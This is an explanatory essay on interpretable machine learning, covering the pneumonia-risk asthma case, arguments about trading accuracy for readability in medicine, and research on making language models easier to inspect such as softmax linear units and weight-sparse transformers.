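The second justification is that people can correct an error they can see. Caruana (2017) puts this most strongly in slides from a talk, arguing that even a model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use unless a human expert could understand and edit it.

The asthma rule supports this, but the team caught it because it looked wrong as well as being visible. The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognised either pattern, even though several of its models were readable. An error that matched doctors' expectations would be even harder to notice.

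People may also check a model less well when they can see how it works. This happened with the overpriced apartments, and *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (2024) warns of the same problem among medical staff.

Larger models are also harder to inspect. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It was as accurate as boosted trees (both had an AUC of 0.78) but had more than 4,000 terms. The researchers suggest sorting the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's risk. This can help a doctor understand one prediction, but a term that endangers a small group of patients could easily go unread.

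The team could also have used the readable rules to find problems, repaired the data and then trained a neural network. This would have fixed the asthma problem, but the team's main worry would have remained: the networks, being more accurate than the rules, might have learned other harmful patterns that the rules had missed.

### Improving the data

A readable model can help experts find faults in the data, as it helped the power engineers in Rudin's project on New York's manholes. According to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the most accurate models that team found were small ones with meaningful features. The team gave up no accuracy, so the case is a good argument for reading models during development but not for accepting lower accuracy.

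The pneumonia model's graph for heart rate had an odd shape. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero and none had one between 40 and 120, because the database stored normal readings as zero. A note in the 1997 paper had already explained this, so the team could have learned it without any model, but the graph made it hard to overlook.

### Reasons for patients and doctors

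The fourth reason is fairness. *"Just" accuracy?* (2022) argues that fair procedures require explainability when AI allocates medical resources, and a hospital bed is such a resource. With the additive model, a patient sent home could learn that asthma had lowered her score, and object. With a neural network, she would get an approximate explanation at best, and might object to a factor that had played no part in the decision.

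This argument doesn't depend on the readable model being safer, so another model's better accuracy can't fully rebut it. A hospital also can't use it to decide how much accuracy to give up. Most patients would presumably want both a reason and a good chance of survival. A reason can also accurately reflect how the model works and still be a bad one, as with the asthma term.

Doctors also have a practical need to understand what a model leaves out. Cooper and colleagues noted in 1997 that a decision to treat someone at home should also depend on things outside the model, such as whether any family members can help. A doctor who can see the list of terms knows that this is missing and can allow for it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* points out that COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, leaves out how serious the current crime is, and that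 many judges may not know they have to consider it separately.

The same paper warns about typing errors. If staff enter 130 items and get 1% of them wrong, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The figure would be 37% for the 46 variables in the pneumonia data and 18% for the 20 in the 1997 logistic regression. Many of these errors will not change a decision, though, and a model with many inputs may depend less on each one.

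In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes, which gives designers a reason to build interpretable ones. Even a very accurate model helps nobody if doctors ignore it. But if doctors' preference is the only obstacle, evidence that the black box saves more lives might change their minds.

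### The case for the more accurate model

Members of the pneumonia project also argued against giving up accuracy. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) concluded that even small gains in accuracy would probably bring significant benefits. The study trained 11 models on 1,601 patients to predict death or severe complications, and a neural network did best on 686 others. About 4.1 million Americans a year developed this kind of pneumonia, and hospital care cost 18 to 28 times as much as care at home. If a better model led to the right decision for one more patient in a hundred, that would be 41,000 patients a year.

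Breiman objected to the way people frame the choice, writing, "The goal is not interpretability, but accurate information." His example used records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died. Predicting that everyone survives gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression with all 19 variables reduced this to 17.4%, and a random forest to 12.3%.

The two models also differed in which variables they identified as important. The logistic regression's coefficients pointed to variables 7 and 11, but a logistic regression using only those two had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than predicting that everyone survives. The forest pointed to variables 12 and 17, and a forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3%. A logistic regression using only variable 12 had an error rate of 15.7%, lower than one using all 19 variables. A doctor who relied on the logistic regression's coefficients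 would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which variables best predict survival from hepatitis, and the forest's results would have helped correct it.

This is a serious objection to choosing logistic regression because it seems easy to understand, but it is less helpful with the asthma problem. A forest trained on the pneumonia records would have given accurate information about patients who received the usual care, but the hospital needed information about patients sent home. Breiman accepted that a model accurate in one setting may need data from a new setting to be accurate there. By that standard, none of the pneumonia models was ready to be used to decide who should go home.

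The philosopher Alex John London made the most influential version of the argument for medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers still can't explain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients were right to take both, because there was good evidence that they helped. On this view, a hospital should require the same kind of evidence for a predictive model, and patients may die if it refuses a more accurate one because nobody can explain it. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (2023) argues that physicians should avoid straightforward uses of black-box AI, but describes London's point as the best objection to that position. Doctors' judgement is often opaque too. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* observes that intuition and implicit bias can affect who gets a bed in intensive care.

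Seen this way, the neural network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, for patients with asthma too, and the mistake would have been to use that prediction for another purpose. The remedy would be to test each model on the exact decision it is meant to support and to forbid other uses. Reading the model might make things worse, because someone who sees that asthma lowers the score may conclude that asthma protects people.

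But the comparison with drugs has weaknesses. Unlike lithium, the pneumonia network had not been through trials. The team hoped to run one, and first had to decide which models were safe enough to try on patients. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that explanations are useful at this stage because developers can discard a clinically implausible model before spending time and money on a trial. They also point out that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only specialists may operate X-ray machines, for example, because someone has to understand how the machine can fail.

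Trial results may also transfer less well for models than for drugs. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) cites the argument that a model can do much worse at another hospital in the same city if the patients or records there differ. A hospital would then need to keep checking the model after the trial, whether or not anyone can interpret it.

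Cinà and colleagues report no clinical results and accept that explanations cannot replace rigorous testing, but they deny that a hospital must choose between them. That seems right when both are available, but it doesn't settle which model to use when the interpretable one is less accurate. *Lost in digitalization* (2026) still discusses the comparison with unexplained treatments, as the "proof is in the pudding" argument.

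### Weighing known errors against hidden ones

A rough calculation, using invented numbers, can show what the choice depends on. Suppose a hospital group wants a model to decide which of 10,000 pneumonia patients to treat at home. Tests suggest that ordinary errors by a neural network would cause 20 deaths, while those by a readable model would cause 26.

Either model may also have a hidden flaw like the asthma rule. Suppose such a flaw would send home 500 patients who need intensive care, and raise their risk of death from 5% to 15%. That would cause 50 more deaths. Experts have reviewed both models as well as they can, and the chance that a flaw remains is 30% for the network and 10% for the readable model. The expected number of deaths is

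$$\text{deaths from ordinary errors} + \text{chance of a hidden flaw} \times \text{deaths it would cause}$$

| | Neural network | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from ordinary errors | 20 | 26 |
| Chance of a hidden flaw | 30% | 10% |
| Deaths a flaw would cause | 50 | 50 |
| Expected deaths | **35** | **31** |

The less accurate model is the better choice here. In general, it is better if

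$$(q_{\text{network}} - q_{\text{readable}}) \times 50 > 6$$

where $q$ is the chance that a flaw remains. Reading the model therefore has to reduce that chance by more than 12 percentage points. If a trial and close monitoring brought it down to 5% for both models, the expected deaths would be 22.5 for the network and 28.5 for the readable model, and the hospitals should use the network. London's argument is strongest in that situation. The pneumonia project was closer to the first one, because nobody had yet tried any of the models on patients.

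The hospitals could estimate most of these quantities. They can count ordinary errors in held-out data, provided the patients in those data resemble the ones they will treat. Doctors can make an informed guess at how many patients receive unusual care and what would happen to them without it. It is hardest to estimate how much reviewers reduce the chance of a hidden flaw by reading the model, because nobody can count the flaws they missed.

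A test with planted flaws, like the one proposed for hospital mortality models, would give a rough estimate, though real flaws may be harder to spot. The pneumonia data are slightly discouraging, because the original project recognised only the asthma pattern and not the other two suspicious patterns that Caruana and colleagues describe, which involve chronic lung disease and chest pain.

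## Language models built to be easier to read

The pneumonia project could replace its neural networks with a logistic regression of 20 variables, but language models have no such substitute, because no model small enough to read predicts text nearly as well. Some researchers have instead changed a language model's design or training so that people who inspect it can understand more of its parts. Anthropic tried this in 2022 by changing one formula, with almost no loss in performance. OpenAI went much further in 2025 by removing nearly all of a model's connections, which makes a model of a given ability at least a hundred times as expensive to train.

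### Making neurons compete

Each neuron in a language model adds up its inputs and passes the total, $x$, through an activation function, which sets how active the neuron becomes. A common choice is approximately $x \cdot \text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$, where the sigmoid is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that depends only on the neuron's own total. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced it with a multiplier that also depends on the other neurons in the layer:

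$$\text{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The multipliers in a layer add up to 1, so a neuron with a large total leaves little for the rest. These are approximate results for a layer of four neurons:

| Totals | Activity after SoLU |
|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0, 0 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ |

A pattern that has a neuron to itself passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore favour giving a pattern its own neuron.

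On its own, the new function made models perform as if they were 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed overall size, restored the performance. With LayerNorm, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters did as well as ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. Training slowed by less than 1%.

To test whether the neurons had become easier to understand, team members rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each neuron, they spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages that strongly activated it. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category, such as phrases about music, explained at least 80% of its strongest activity.

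In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%, or from roughly 20 neurons to 25, which could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in large models may represent concepts too sophisticated to recognise in two minutes. They also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. It scored about halfway between the standard model and the SoLU model, so the new activation function may explain only part of the improvement.

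All three raters accepted more of the SoLU neurons than of the ordinary neurons, but by different margins. Each accepted about 60% of the SoLU neurons, while one accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and the other two about 40%.

### What the raters could not see

LayerNorm may undo what SoLU does. If a passage contains only patterns that the network spreads over many neurons, SoLU shrinks all of the activity, but LayerNorm scales it up again before the next layer receives it. The network can then keep using these patterns at levels of activity so low that a rater who looks at the strongest examples never sees them.

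One member of the team tested this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", by checking whether about a thousand passages fitted that description. Weak activity was much more likely to be unrelated to those words after LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, but Elhage and colleagues considered the effect too striking to be an artefact. They still regarded SoLU as an improvement, but warned that it could mislead researchers into thinking they had understood every feature.

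They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about the rating itself, because the examples that activate a neuron most strongly can hide its other meanings, especially once researchers design models to make strong activations easy to interpret. This is another example of Goodhart's law, here applied to human ratings rather than a formula.

### Removing the connections

A model's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network affects another. In an ordinary ("dense") model almost no weight is exactly zero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights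 they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero.

The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task it looked for a circuit, the smallest part of the model that can still do the task. The parts, or nodes, are neurons, attention channels (which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones) and the points where a layer reads its input or writes its output. An algorithm removes a node by freezing it at its average value over the training data, and learns which nodes to keep by minimising

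$$\text{error on the task} + k \cdot \text{number of nodes kept}$$

This is the same kind of penalty that keeps a rule set short. The search stops at a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The team measures interpretability mainly by the number of edges (non-zero weights between the remaining nodes), averaged over the tasks.

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. When the researchers froze only the nodes in a circuit, performance on the task fell sharply, so the model depends on those nodes.

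### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works in three steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (a unit that gathers information from earlier tokens) uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value from there to the end of the string.
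3. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value a single one.

An attention head gives each earlier token a share of its attention and adds up the values, weighted by those shares. Suppose a string consists of an opening double mark and two words, and the head gives them shares of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 (invented numbers). The mark has the value +1 and the words have 0, so the result is

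$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.9$$

and the model closes the string with a double mark. With a single mark the result would be −0.9.

Another circuit, from a different sparse model, determines whether a list in Python should end with one square bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would close too few brackets in a very long nested list, because the average would be diluted. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This successful prediction about inputs they had not yet tried is the best evidence in the paper that the researchers had understood something about the model.

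### Is a smaller circuit easier to understand?

Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and their own examples show why:

| | Quotation marks | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the circuit | 12 | 7 |
| Edges in the circuit | 9 | 4 |
| All connections of the main components | 41 | 283 |

The bracket circuit has less than half as many edges, but its explanation is harder to follow because it involves an average and a threshold, and the team was less sure of it. Its components also have far more connections that play no part in the task, and the team doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without already knowing the task. The edge count is low partly because the researchers worked by hand to remove redundant parts and rescale others to compensate. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day.

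Whether a sparse model is judged simpler can depend on what the researcher counts. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, pruned image classifiers by removing weights after training, which takes less compute than training a model to be sparse. The circuits for recognising a class of image then contained about three to nine times fewer weights, but no fewer nodes. Zhang prefers to count nodes because those are what a reader has to interpret, and by that measure the pruned models were no simpler.

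*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) nevertheless makes a good argument for small circuits. To prove that a circuit contains nothing superfluous, a researcher has to test every subset of its edges. A computer can test all $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ subsets of a 13-edge circuit, but not all $2^{400}$ subsets of a 400-edge one. Size therefore limits which claims about a circuit anyone can check. A circuit that is easier to check isn't necessarily easier to understand, and none of these studies compared how well people predicted the model when given small and large circuits.

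The more serious problem is that a small circuit may not describe the model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse models on children's stories and mostly reproduced the finding that their circuits are smaller. Drori then searched for a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right over 95% of the time, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". The model had never learned the nonsense task, so the search was partly building the circuit itself.

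In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. The full model was right 89% of the time when the two people were opposite sexes and 81% when they were the same sex. Drori ran the search 100 times using only opposite-sex sentences. Many of the resulting circuits picked the opposite of the second person's sex, so they failed almost completely on same-sex sentences. A reader would understand one of these circuits but get the wrong idea of how the full model works.

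Part of the cause is LayerNorm. With most nodes gone, the total activity is small, so LayerNorm scales up the faint signal from the remaining nodes. When Drori held the scaling at its level in the full model, the circuits became much larger. LayerNorm can distort both Anthropic's human ratings and OpenAI's edge count by letting a network use activity that the researcher either has not looked at or has removed. The two measures otherwise have little in common, since the raters judged whether a single neuron suggests a meaning and the edge count ignores meaning.

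Drori blames the search rather than the sparse training. The results also apply less directly to OpenAI's circuits than they may seem to, because Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero instead of to their average. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones, with about 100 more nodes in the circuit for choosing between "he" and "she".

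A test of individual weights avoids this search. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short program to describe those places, and the weight passed if the description was also accurate on new text. One weight in OpenAI's model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". About 15% of the non-zero weights they sampled in that model passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model. In a fairer comparison between a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained with the same architecture, the figures were 9.6% and 1.5%. The test shows when a weight matters but not what it does, and most weights in the sparse models failed it.

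### The cost, and what it might buy

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software would only partly close this gap, because AI chips get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a matrix with a few weights scattered among zeros has no such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other circuits do about 60 trillion.

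In a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. Training for longer improved the predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The team has not managed to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and does not expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models.

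Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had tried to avoid this problem by looking for a change that was nearly free. They argued that no company would spend millions of dollars more on a model of the same ability just to make it easier to interpret. OpenAI's researchers don't propose to deploy their models. One of them writes, in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that the special training is a downside they accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

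In return for the expense, the researchers hope to learn about other models. They would like to build a series of readable models, up to the ability of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and catalogue the mechanisms that recur in them. If dense models use the same mechanisms, researchers would know what to look for. Dense models also made the bracket mistake, which is some evidence that they share mechanisms with sparse models. Sparse and dense models also have trouble with largely the same tokens, which is some evidence too, though two models can have trouble with the same tokens for different reasons.

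The team also trained a sparse model together with a dense one, adding "bridges" that translate each layer's activity from one model to the other. They then changed the value in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and passed the change across the bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close with a single quotation mark, even though its input had opened with a double one. A similar experiment on line endings had a weaker effect. The experiments covered only two tasks and used four-layer models, so they show that the approach can work but do not yet establish it as a method.

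The obvious objection is that closing a quotation mark is a very simple task. Commenting on Gao's summary (posted as leogao, 2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the approach could reach the circuits behind a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says there is no guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems, and the paper itself acknowledges that such systems may do complex tasks in ways that can't be described simply. Most of SoLU's benefit had disappeared at 50 billion parameters, and OpenAI's sparse models are far smaller than that, so their benefit may also shrink at larger scales.

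Some work from 2026 tries to make models easier to read with less loss in accuracy. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) limit neuron activity instead of weights. Only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer of their small model can be active at a time. The rest are exactly zero, so a later operation cannot amplify faint activity in them. The neurons scored 0.87 on an automatic test of descriptions, compared with 0.61 for a dense model that predicted text equally well (guessing gives 0.5). The dense model needed only an eighth as many neurons.

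Senthil Kumar starts from existing models with up to about four billion parameters and gives them a little extra training that concentrates one behaviour in fewer connections. The resulting circuits were smaller than those from the best standard search in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of eight on average. But the extra training changes the model the researcher set out to understand. For one well-studied task, the new circuit contained only part of the mechanism earlier researchers had documented.

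Special training may also be less necessary than it seemed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that the neurons of ordinary language models describe a model's activity as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do, and they trace circuits directly through those neurons. This would take far less compute than training a new model, although Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's 0.4% suggests that the individual connections in such a circuit would still be very hard to explain.
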